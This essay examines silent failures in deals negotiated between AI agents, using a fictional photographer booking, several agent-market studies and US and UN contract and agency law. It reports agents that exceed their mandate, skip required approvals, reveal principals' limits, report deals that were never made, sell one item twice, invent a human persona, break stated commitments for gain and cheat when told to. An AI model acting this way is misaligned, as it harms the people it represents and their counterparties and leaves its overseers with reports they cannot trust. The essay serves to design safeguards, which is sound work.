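# Checking deals made between AI agents with the people they act for

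## What can go wrong when two AI agents make a deal and neither notices?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone and chooses most of the steps itself. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments on behalf of people, and treat them as market participants that can search, negotiate and transact. Most of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can haggle in ordinary language with a shop, a stranger or another agent.

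A *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The *counterparty* is the agent or principal on the other side of the deal. The *mandate* is what the principal has authorised the agent to do, including any limits. A *commitment* is a step that binds a principal or sets money or goods moving, such as accepting an offer or paying. Before a commitment, the agents can clear up a misunderstanding with a few more messages. Afterwards, somebody has to get a payment back, go through with something they did not want, or argue about it. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* as a fair description of this arrangement, since an actor there who makes a covenant by someone's authority binds that person as if they had made it themselves.

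*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) argues that a person who sends an agent to settle a refund or sell a bicycle hands over the authority to bind them, private information, and a stake in the outcome. If the other side is human, that human may spot a mistake before it does harm. If both sides are software, it is possible that nobody reads the exchange. Each person gets a report from their own agent, and both agents can report success even when one side never made the deal. A fault that neither agent detects or reports is a *silent failure*, and it can persist because each agent judges the deal by its own account of the talks. Four safeguards do not depend on either agent noticing the fault: limits on what an agent may spend or agree to, a signed record of the terms shared by both sides, confirmation by both people before the deal binds, and reconciliation (comparing the two sides' records afterwards).

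### One booking, six silent failures

In a fictional example, Ana needs a photographer for an event on 14 June. She tells her agent to spend at most $1,000 and mentions that she wants the unedited files as well as the finished pictures. Ben is a photographer whose agent answers enquiries and takes bookings for him. After a few minutes of messages, the two agents agree on six hours for $900, with a $300 deposit due at once. Ana's agent reports that it has hired Ben, and Ben's agent reports that it has filled the day. If all has gone well, both reports are true, but the agents can send nearly the same reports when something has gone badly wrong.

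Suppose Ben's agent quoted his travel charge early in the talks and recorded the job as $900 plus $150 for travel, while Ana's agent took $900 to be the whole price. This is a case of *mismatched terms*, where the two sides hold different terms or read the same words differently. Each record makes sense by itself, so nobody notices the difference until Ben sends an invoice for $1,050. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, uses an automated judge that flags, among other behaviours, a closely related fault, in which an agent's messages reveal a false belief about an offer's terms or about whether an offer is pending, accepted or final. The judge compares the messages with the logged history of the negotiation, which neither Ana nor Ben is likely to read.

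That definition also covers a worse case, the *phantom agreement*, in which at least one agent reports a deal that the two sides never concluded. For example, Ben's agent writes that 14 June is free and that $900 would be fine. Ana's agent takes this for an acceptance and tells her that she has a photographer. Ben's agent was waiting for a formal booking and has logged only an enquiry, so Ben later sells the day to someone else. His agent has told him nothing false, which makes the fault hard to find from his side. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a real instance from an experiment on contract negotiation, in which one agent reported that a contract was "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its team found no approval where the file should have been.

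*Exceeded authority* means that an agent commits its principal to something outside its current mandate. Halfway through the talks, Ana gets a bill for the venue and cuts her limit from $1,000 to $800. Her agent closes at $900 anyway because it is still following her first instruction. Ben's agent cannot see Ana's mandate, so it has no reason to object. Liu built this situation into a test of negotiating agents. In 30% of the test situations, a simulated principal tightened the limit at the third turn, and any agreement that met the old limit but not the new one counted as a "stale-mandate breach". The simulated principals also required agents to get approval before accepting offers in a certain range or sharing certain documents. Depending on the model, agents skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes.

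An agent can also stay within its mandate and still make a deal its user doesn't want. Ana wants the unedited files, but this never comes up in the negotiation. The agents agree on six hours, $900 and the deposit, and their records match, but Ana has hired a photographer who won't give her those files. Such an *unwanted deal* leaves no discrepancy to find, because the missing condition appears in neither record. An agent can also overstate what its user wants. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* lists "preference hardening", in which an agent presents its user's soft preference to the other side as an absolute requirement. If Ana would happily have given up the unedited files for a discount, an agent that declares them non-negotiable may lose her the discount or lead Ben to turn down the job.

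Even when an agreement is sound, payment or delivery may not follow its terms, which is called *faulty execution*. Ana's agent sends the $300 deposit, the connection drops before a receipt arrives, and the agent sends it again. Both payments go through. Ana's agent reports that it has paid the deposit, and Ben's agent reports that the deposit has arrived. Both reports are true, but neither mentions the second payment. A seller's agent can also cause faulty execution by selling the same thing twice. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated second-hand market in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 promised one tablet to two buyers. Read alone, either conversation could look like an ordinary sale. Ben's agent could likewise promise 14 June to two people.

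The last case is *disclosure*, in which an agent reveals something its principal needed kept private. To sound reasonable, Ana's agent writes that her budget is $1,000 and it cannot go higher. Talks that would have ended at $900 now end at $1,000. The records agree, the price is within the mandate, and Ana is likely to think she got what she paid for. Liu measured how much an agent loses by stating its limit. The counterparty in the test follows a fixed script, and once it learns the agent's limit, it offers exactly that figure and holds to it. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit private captured 0.70 of the available gain, on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best a faithful agent could get. The same agent captured nothing when it added one sentence stating its limit. The 17 language models in the study disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. Liu notes that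 the scripted opponent is deliberately harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so the 0.70 is closer to what an agent could lose by disclosing its limit to a capable opponent than to what it usually loses now. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* also suggests that disclosure is common, reporting that buyers' agents in competitive settings routinely leaked private spending policies to sellers.

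### Project Deal: agents trading for real people

Most of this evidence comes from simulations with imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their real belongings. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran the experiment for a week in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from among the employees of its San Francisco office, and published it in April 2026. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had a budget of $100, which Anthropic afterwards paid to the participant as a gift card, plus their sales and minus their purchases.

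The market was a Slack channel. The software called on agents in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a sale. They bargained in ordinary language, with no set protocol for making an agreement. No human stepped in once trading began, and no agent asked the person it acted for to approve a deal before closing it. Anthropic adds in a footnote that this "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world."

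Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, but participants carried out the deals from only one. In that market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after finishing a survey about the results. They then brought in their items and exchanged them.

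In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from a list of more than 500 items, for a total of just over $4,000. Participants who rated single deals for fairness gave them about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked participants whether they would pay for such a service, and 46% said yes. The pilot showed that agents can represent both sides of a market and leave most people content.

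In one unwanted deal, a participant learned at the exchange that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but it couldn't tell from a short interview that he already had that snowboard, and the rules didn't let it ask. Because the buyer and seller agreed on the item and the price, comparing their records would not have revealed the problem.

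Another agent made things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home, with a remarkable chair. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human chatting online. The outing took place and nobody was worse off, but in a footnote Anthropic treats such confabulations as an illustration of what could go wrong outside an experiment without further safeguards. An invented insurance policy or delivery date might do harm.

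Anthropic used the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets to estimate how the model on each side affected the price. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals by Haiku agents at 4.06 and deals by Opus agents at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, some may have sensed a small difference that the survey couldn't detect, but the results do rule out an obvious disadvantage.

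A low price is not in itself one of the six failures, since the bike's owner may have been willing to take $38. But the ratings undermine the hope that principals will notice failures and report them. Baronchelli attributes the result to participants seeing only the deal they got and not the one they might have got. A disclosure would go unnoticed for the same reason. If Ana pays $1,000 for a photographer she could have had for $900, she has nothing to compare the price with and would probably rate the deal as fair.

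Project Deal was not designed to measure how often silent failures happen. Anthropic ran it to learn whether agents could trade for people and whether stronger models would gain an advantage. Several features of the pilot also made such failures less likely. The participants were colleagues in one office with little reason to cheat each other, and one told his agent not to haggle because he wanted his coworkers to think he was nice. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The agents bargained in one shared channel, so both sides of a sale could go back to the same messages. Anthropic settled every account at the end, so the agents moved no money and a double payment like Ana's could hardly happen. Buyers also met sellers in person, where anyone could see that an item was missing or broken.

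### Project Swap: what the agents did not know

Anthropic followed the pilot with a more controlled study, *Project Swap*, published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent onto an open trading floor to swap books with other people's agents. To test how well each agent understood the person it acted for, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared that ranking with the agent's.

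The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, where random guessing would average 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about five more right than chance would predict. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and perhaps it is. Once trading started, the agents did well with the information they had. According to Anthropic's analysis, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and much less because of how they traded. The snowboard and Ana's condition about the files both fit that explanation, since a better negotiator can't act on a condition it never received. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. That matters for people who hope to prevent bad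 deals by wording their requests more carefully, although a missing fact and a badly worded instruction are different problems.

### How often it happens

Estimates of how often this happens have to come from simulation, where the experimenter knows the truth about every item and every limit. Across the 17 models in Liu's study, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, meaning the agent accepted terms worse than the current limit, acted without a required approval, or revealed something confidential. The rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. Models that closed more deals also tended to serve their principals better overall, which lends some support to the usual success rates. But reaching an agreement was weak evidence that the particular agreement was sound. Liu tested open-weight models, several of them quite small, with extended reasoning off or low,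 against an opponent designed to exploit mistakes. Stronger agents would presumably do better.

BazaarBench comes closer to an open market. Wang and colleagues filled three simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each and let them trade for 30 simulated days, using items and prices from a sample of eBay listings. They then copied each market, put the model under test in control of 20 agents, and ran the copy for another week. The agents' ordinary instructions told them to list only things they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal details private. The platform counted a deal as completed once both agents had confirmed it.

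Under those instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Of all committed deals, 27% were completed with at least one failure by a tested agent, ranging from 19% for the best model to 33% for the worst. That share needs careful reading because the failures include sharing personal details and confirming a deal before delivery, which were the most frequent kinds of attempt. A stricter measure, which counts only deals that a tested seller completed although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised, came to 141 of 916, or 15.4%. In 137 of those 141, the buyer's agent had carried out the simulated inspection and still confirmed the deal.

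The platform in BazaarBench does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. Wang and colleagues chose this because private sellers who arrange sales by message have no way to reserve items either, so a shop with a stock system would see fewer double sales. When the instructions added sales and purchase targets with deadlines of a few days, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although nothing in the new instructions called for this.

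Wang and colleagues also gave agents a motive to cheat, which Project Deal had not done. They told the tested agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing things they did not own. The share of tested sellers' deals that completed with an unavailable or overstated item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Yet the platform still recorded 83% of all deals as completed, down from 86%, so anyone who watched only the two agents' confirmations would have seen little change. Average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of items that the sellers had never held.

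Nearly all of that gain disappears if every inspection exposes a missing or overstated item and the buyer then refuses it. When Wang and colleagues recalculated on that assumption, earnings were $17.65 a week under the honest instructions and $18.18 under the dishonest ones. Every bad sale that still counted as completed under the dishonest instructions involved shipped goods, which had no inspection step. Anthropic's employees handed their goods over in person, so they had that protection without anyone designing it. Ana cannot inspect a day's photography before 14 June, and by then she will have paid the deposit.

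## Why not let the agents check each other?

The easiest way to catch a silent failure would be an automatic check before anyone commits. Each agent could repeat the terms back to the other, or a third model could read the transcript and flag anything odd. Either check would add a few messages and take none of Ana's or Ben's time. People who exchange critical information by voice have long repeated it back to each other, and it works well for them.

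### Repeating the terms back

In air traffic control, the routine is called readback. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case, in which a controller gives a pilot the radio frequency for the next control centre and the pilot repeats it so that the controller can correct a mistake. Hospital laboratories do the same when they telephone urgent test results. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports 29 errors in 822 such calls, a rate of 3.5%. Readback corrected all of them and took 12.8 seconds per call. The true rate may have been higher, since an error nobody noticed during the readback would probably not have been counted.

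Readback can't catch a mistake in the original message. If a controller gives the wrong frequency and the pilot hears it correctly, the pilot will read back the same wrong frequency. Lennertz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of reports from the airspace around Kansas City, which found that the controller had issued the wrong frequency in 14% of cases of lost contact. They expect written messages to eliminate readback errors, but add that a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can still misread one.

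AI agents already write to each other, so they start with the advantage that Lennertz and colleagues expect for pilots. Ana's agent receives "six hours for $900" exactly as Ben's agent sent it and can repeat it word for word. But Ben's agent may count an hour of setup in the six, while Ana's agent expects six hours of photography. Both can confirm "six hours" without discovering the difference. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, that such misunderstandings happen even when agents fill in a standard form, because the two sides may understand a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently.

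Repetition can also make a false belief look more solid. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different developers didn't help, because they all relied on the same empty file.

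### Agreements that agents do not keep

Even if both agents mean the same thing, one may still act differently a moment later. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using a game in which two agents shared a limited supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent had a budget and three private projects, each of which paid out for a particular mix of resources. The agents could send up to five messages each, then each submitted a purchase without seeing the other's. If the two purchases together exceeded the supply of any resource, both agents got nothing for that round. A game lasted four rounds.

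Yao and colleagues ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. They kept only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects, so that poor results could be attributed to the exchange between the agents rather than the arithmetic. In the scenarios with the most conflict, pairs that could communicate earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that could not. But the agents still asked for more than the supply in 15.7% of all rounds, and in 24.7% of rounds in the high-conflict scenarios.

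Some of the failures Yao and colleagues identify only make a deal worse than it could have been. Agents fell back on equal shares of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Agents also stuck to early plans, repeating the same split in 29% of the 339 rounds where they had stayed within the supply but could have done better. When the software wiped one agent's memory after each round, the rate of finding the best joint plan fell by 6 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 8 for Qwen, though Sonnet did slightly better.

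The remaining failure, in which agents settled on quantities in conversation and then submitted something else, matters more for Ana and Ben. In some cases the agent that had proposed a split recalculated its purchase from scratch, and its private reasoning never mentioned the proposal. In others an agent proposed a plan, heard the other accept it, and switched to a purchase that paid it more. A model used to judge the transcripts flagged an agent for departing from a stated commitment without warning in 17% of all rounds, and in 42% of the rounds where the agents exceeded the supply. A readback just before the purchase might have reminded an agent of the plan, but the agent could also have repeated the plan correctly and still bought something else.

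The agents were told to maximise their own reward, so some of these reversals may have been deliberate. Yao and colleagues leave it to later work to separate broken promises from forgotten ones. They also did not test flagship models, which would presumably keep track of their commitments better. Encouragingly, after a round in which agents had exceeded the supply, they repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time. But the game's fixed rules had exposed that mistake. Ana and Ben have no such rules to rely on, and may first learn of a problem when an invoice arrives.

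Yao and colleagues also tested several fixes. In one set of 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, they showed both agents all of each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents held incompatible beliefs about the situation fell from 37.5% to 1%, and the share that exceeded the supply fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. Abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%, and agents stuck to early plans about twice as often. Full openness would also be expensive for Ana, because her agent would have to reveal the most she is willing to pay.

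Changes to the prompt had mixed results. With instructions to begin by sharing their project details, Qwen and Sonnet bought more than the supply in 17.5% of rounds, down from 28.7%. With instructions to reason about the other side's goals, they found the best joint plan in 16.3% of rounds, down from 20.7%. The trials were small, with 20 games for the sharing instruction, so the differences may be due to chance. These results give little reason to expect that a better-worded prompt will make agents keep their agreements.

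### When agents fail to agree at all

A study from ETH Zurich, *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), found a more benign pattern. The researchers gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal and a reason, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No number was worth more than any other, so the agents had no conflicting interests.

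Even so, in 600 games without malicious agents, only 41.6% ended with every agent on the same valid number. Most failures were timeouts or stalled talks. When Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents, the groups agreed even less often, but they seldom ended on an invalid result. A timeout would be a nuisance for Ana, but she would know that she has no photographer and could look for another.

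The two studies probably got different results because their tasks differ. In the ETH game, the agreement is a single number, and the simulator checks whether all the honest agents hold it. Agents have no later step in which they could break the agreement. In the game that Yao and colleagues designed, agents first talk and then act, as they do when they book a photographer and pay a deposit. Berdoz and colleagues also tested only two small models in the ETH game. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67% of games and Qwen3-8B in 16%. The ETH result is therefore weak evidence about how often today's agents fail to agree, and better evidence that when a simple, checkable commitment fails, the failure tends to be visible.

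It also suggests that telling agents to be suspicious of the other side may make them miss some good deals. The larger model succeeded 59% of the time when the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present and 75% of the time when it didn't, although every agent was honest in both cases.

### A third model as referee

A third model with no stake in the outcome could read the whole conversation. It would catch some obvious cases, such as an "agreement" that Ben's agent never accepted. But a transcript contains only what the agents wrote, so the reviewer would miss a limit that Ana lowered in another app, unedited files she never mentioned, or a second payment.

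The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They recommend mixing models from different sources, especially where one model checks another. Yao and colleagues found some support for mixing. In their high-conflict scenarios, pairs of Sonnet and GPT-5 mini exceeded the supply in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30% for two Sonnets and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The advantage shrank when the agents' goals were more compatible.

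Yao and colleagues also compared their model judges with human annotators on 40 rounds, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge did fairly well at spotting abandoned commitments (kappa 0.63), but it saw the agents' final purchases as well as their messages. The judges did worst at deciding whether the agents had cleared up a misunderstanding, where the better of two models scored 0.30. The humans judged that the agents had done so in 15% of the rounds, and the two models put it at 40% and 47.5%. Forty rounds is a small sample, but a reviewer with that tendency would approve deals in which the misunderstanding remained.

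### A structured acknowledgement

Reid and colleagues propose a stricter form of readback. Before either side commits, both agents produce a *structured acknowledgement*, a statement of the terms in a fixed format. The principals can review these statements, and software can check them for differences. For Ana and Ben, the fields might be the date, the hours, the total price including travel, the deposit and the files Ben will deliver. If Ana's agent enters $900 as the total and Ben's agent enters $1,050, a simple comparison stops the booking. If Ben's agent sends no acknowledgement, there is no deal to report.

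A form can also lead an agent to ask about a condition that nobody mentioned. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes a travel request to a booking agent. In free text, the request leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. On a form, the empty field makes the booking agent ask. A field for unedited files could prompt a similar question in Ana's case, provided the form's designer thought to include it.

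Reid and colleagues propose the acknowledgement as a design rather than an experimental result, and they note that its fields can still be interpreted in different ways. Each agent also fills in the form from its own understanding. If Ana's agent has missed her new limit, its acknowledgement will repeat the old assumption and match the one from Ben's agent.

### Where a check belongs

Computer scientists met a similar problem when they built the first large networks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network might garble the data, but so might either computer's disk, memory or software. However reliable the network becomes, the copying program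 still has to check the result. It reads the copy back from the second computer's disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compares it with the original's checksum.

A network at M.I.T. showed what happens without that final check. It verified the data on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked one local network to the next, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. Then one gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied, so every hop still passed. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to find the damage by comparing files with old listings by hand.

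A readback between agents resembles the check on a single hop. It can confirm that a message arrived, but it can't catch a fault in what an agent believed beforehand or does afterwards. Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about delivery receipts. The sender wants to know that the other computer acted on the message, and only the application there can confirm that. They also observe that a network can't suppress a duplicate request sent by the application itself, because it looks like a new message. This happened when Ana's agent paid her deposit twice.

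Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for checks along the way, because they reduce retries. Similarly, agents should probably repeat terms back and fill in acknowledgements, so that Ana and Ben have fewer misunderstandings to deal with. But the outcome of a deal shows up outside the agents' conversation, in a bank account, in Ben's calendar, or in whether Ana got what she wanted. A safeguard meant to catch what both agents miss should use this kind of information, which the agents did not produce. The file checksum suggests three questions to ask about any such safeguard.

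*Does fixed code or a person make the decision?* The checksum comparison is arithmetic, so no wording in the file can make it report a match when the checksums differ. A language model's verdict can change with how an agent phrases its case. People also make mistakes, but only Ana can say whether she wants the deal.

*Does its information bypass the agents' own summaries?* The second computer reads the copy from its own disk instead of relying on the network's report that the file arrived. For a deal, the equivalent could be checking Ana's current limit or the bank's record of what left her account. A full message log is better than an agent's report of the conversation, but it still contains only what the agents said.

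*Does it run every time?* The copying program can't declare a transfer complete until the checksums match. A check that relies on habit is less dependable, even among professionals. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* reports that 96% of calls about critical results included a readback in a study of 121 institutions. *Improving critical value read back failure rate by modifying the notification procedure* describes a setting where 49.5% of results had no successful readback within five minutes. A new procedure cut this to 31.3%, but made no significant difference to the share still without one after 30 minutes. Liu's negotiating agents likewise skipped some of the approvals they were told to get. An agent can skip a check that is only an instruction in its prompt, but not one that must pass before the payment system will pay.

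A readback between two agents fails all three tests, or only the first two if outside software enforces it. A structured acknowledgement does better, because code can compare the two forms and a platform can require them before every booking. But the agents still supply the contents. A spending limit that Ana's bank enforces on each payment passes all three. It would stop her agent from paying a $900 bill after she had cut the limit to $800, but it would allow an $800 booking that left out the unedited files.

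## When does a deal between two agents bind the people behind them?

Suppose the two agents agree on Sunday night to six hours for $900. On Monday morning Ana reads the terms and sees that the unedited files are missing. If the deal does not bind her yet, she can turn it down, and Ben has lost one evening. If it became binding on Sunday, turning it down is a breach of contract, and Ben may claim the money he would have earned. The button she presses could look the same in both cases. A confirmation prevents harm only if it comes before the deal binds, and under the law a deal often becomes binding earlier than a user would guess.

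To decide whether two people made a contract, courts look mostly at their words and conduct and give little weight to what either privately thought. An agent that writes "$900 for six hours, agreed" has produced the usual outward signs of a contract. The hard legal question is whether such messages bind Ana when no person wrote or read them.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. UETA's drafters had simpler programs in mind, but they defined an "electronic agent" broadly, as any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Under section 14, two parties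 can form a contract through the interaction of their electronic agents "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms.

So Ana can't escape the booking just because she was asleep when her agent made it. She could object that she never intended this particular contract, but the drafters say in an official comment that the necessary intention lies in "the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this treats programming and use as if one intention lay behind both, when a developer could build an agent that favours the developer's commercial partners over the user's interests.

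The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines whose action it was.

Under section 10 of UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the result if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly notify the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't agree to give up this right. An online shop that shows customers a summary before they pay gives them this chance to correct errors.

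The right would help Ana if she typed the wrong date into a chat with Ben's agent and the agent booked that date without showing her a summary. It probably wouldn't help if her own agent got the date wrong, because section 10 refers to an error made by the individual. Under that section, the general law of mistake and the parties' contract govern other errors.

Another rule in section 10 is more useful to people who plan ahead. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and Ben follows it but Ana doesn't. If following it would have exposed an error in a message, Ben can avoid the effect of that message. Proskauer's example of such a procedure is having a human confirm the agent's transaction. However, the section covers changes and errors in transmission between the parties, so it may not cover a false belief that an agent held before it sent anything.

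### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Article 5, like section 14 of UETA, provides that a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it.

Article 7 covers attribution, which E-SIGN leaves to other law. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that may help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know what the system was doing at each step, and a surprising outcome does not by itself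 prevent attribution. So when Ana's agent accepts a deal, the acceptance is attributed to Ana.

Article 8 then softens the result. UNCITRAL left it optional because some delegates thought that existing law on mistakes was enough. Under this article, Ben can't rely on something Ana's agent did if two conditions both hold:

- Ana could not reasonably have expected it.
- Ben knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

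The rule would cover some extreme errors. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a man who persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for $1. He could hardly claim he thought the dealer expected this. But suppose Ana has cut her limit to $800 and her agent agrees to $900. The price is ordinary for the work, and Ben can't know about the new limit, so the second condition fails and the contract stands.

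The first condition is uncertain too. Gilbert + Tobin cites an experiment in which shopping agents paid well over the user's maximum for a phone about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% with a mid-range budget. As more people read such results, it becomes harder to argue that an overspend could not reasonably have been expected. The guide also records that delegates had in mind surprises large enough that the party would have refused the contract or wanted fundamentally different terms, so a $100 overrun might not qualify.

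As of April 2026, UNCITRAL's records showed no state that had enacted the model law. Its overview of 13 April (UNCITRAL, 2026) has columns for its other model laws but none for this one. UNCITRAL updates its records as it learns of new enactments, so a recent one could be missing. By comparison, it counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade (2025) may speed up adoption. It covers automated contracting and, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, is meant to help member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts. For now, a court hearing a dispute between Ana and Ben would most likely apply older law.

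### Limits that the other side cannot see

Some of that older law concerns human agents, who have long bought, sold and signed for other people. Courts have had to decide when the agents' deals bind the principal, the person they act for. The American Law Institute summarised the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants them to act. They have *apparent authority* when the other side reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did.

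Suppose Ana hires a human planner and writes to Ben, "She handles all my bookings." Ana privately tells the planner to spend no more than $800, and the planner then books Ben for $900. The planner had no actual authority to spend that much, but the booking still binds Ana because Ben relied on what she wrote and nothing about the price should have made him suspicious. Ana's remedy is against the planner, who broke her instructions and may owe her the $100 difference.

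If courts applied the same rules to software, they would ask what Ana did that Ben could see. Perhaps she registered the agent on a booking platform under her name, connected her card and let it pay for earlier jobs. The agent's own claim of full authority should count for less, since apparent authority has to come from the principal. Ben could reply that choosing the agent and sending it to him were also Ana's acts.

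Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. When Ana cuts her limit halfway through the talks, her agent immediately loses its actual authority to spend $900, but Ben can reasonably go on believing in that authority until he has reason to doubt it. Limits enforced by her bank don't solve this, because the bank may block the payment while the contract still binds her. Ana would then owe Ben $900 that her agent can't pay.

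She could protect herself by telling Ben's agent the limit, but Liu's rule-based negotiator lost its whole gain through that kind of disclosure. She would give up much less by telling Ben's agent that her agent can't conclude anything without her. That notice reveals nothing about price, and once it is given, Ben can't reasonably believe that her agent's word is final.

Ana also has less chance than the planner's employer of getting her money back. Software owns nothing, so she would have to turn to the company that provides it. Proskauer notes that the terms of early agent products generally disclaim responsibility for what the product does and require users to cover claims that arise from its use. Some of those terms may be unenforceable, but Ana would have to go to court to find out, when the amount at stake is probably a hundred dollars.

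### Is the software an agent in the legal sense?

Whether agency law applies to software is disputed. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third)*, thinks it does not. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this view it is a tool, however independently it operates, and the word "agent" in its marketing has no legal weight. A human agent is a legal person who consents to act for the principal, owes the principal duties and can be sued for breaking them, and none of this is true of a program. UNCITRAL's guide also describes automated systems as tools without a will of their own, though the model law leaves any existing agency rules in place.

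Courts have mostly treated software as a tool so far. Gilbert + Tobin discusses a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In August 2026 a US appeals court considered Perplexity's shopping agent, which Amazon wanted to keep off its site. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held on the evidence before it that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The case concerned a computer-misuse statute, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a contract.

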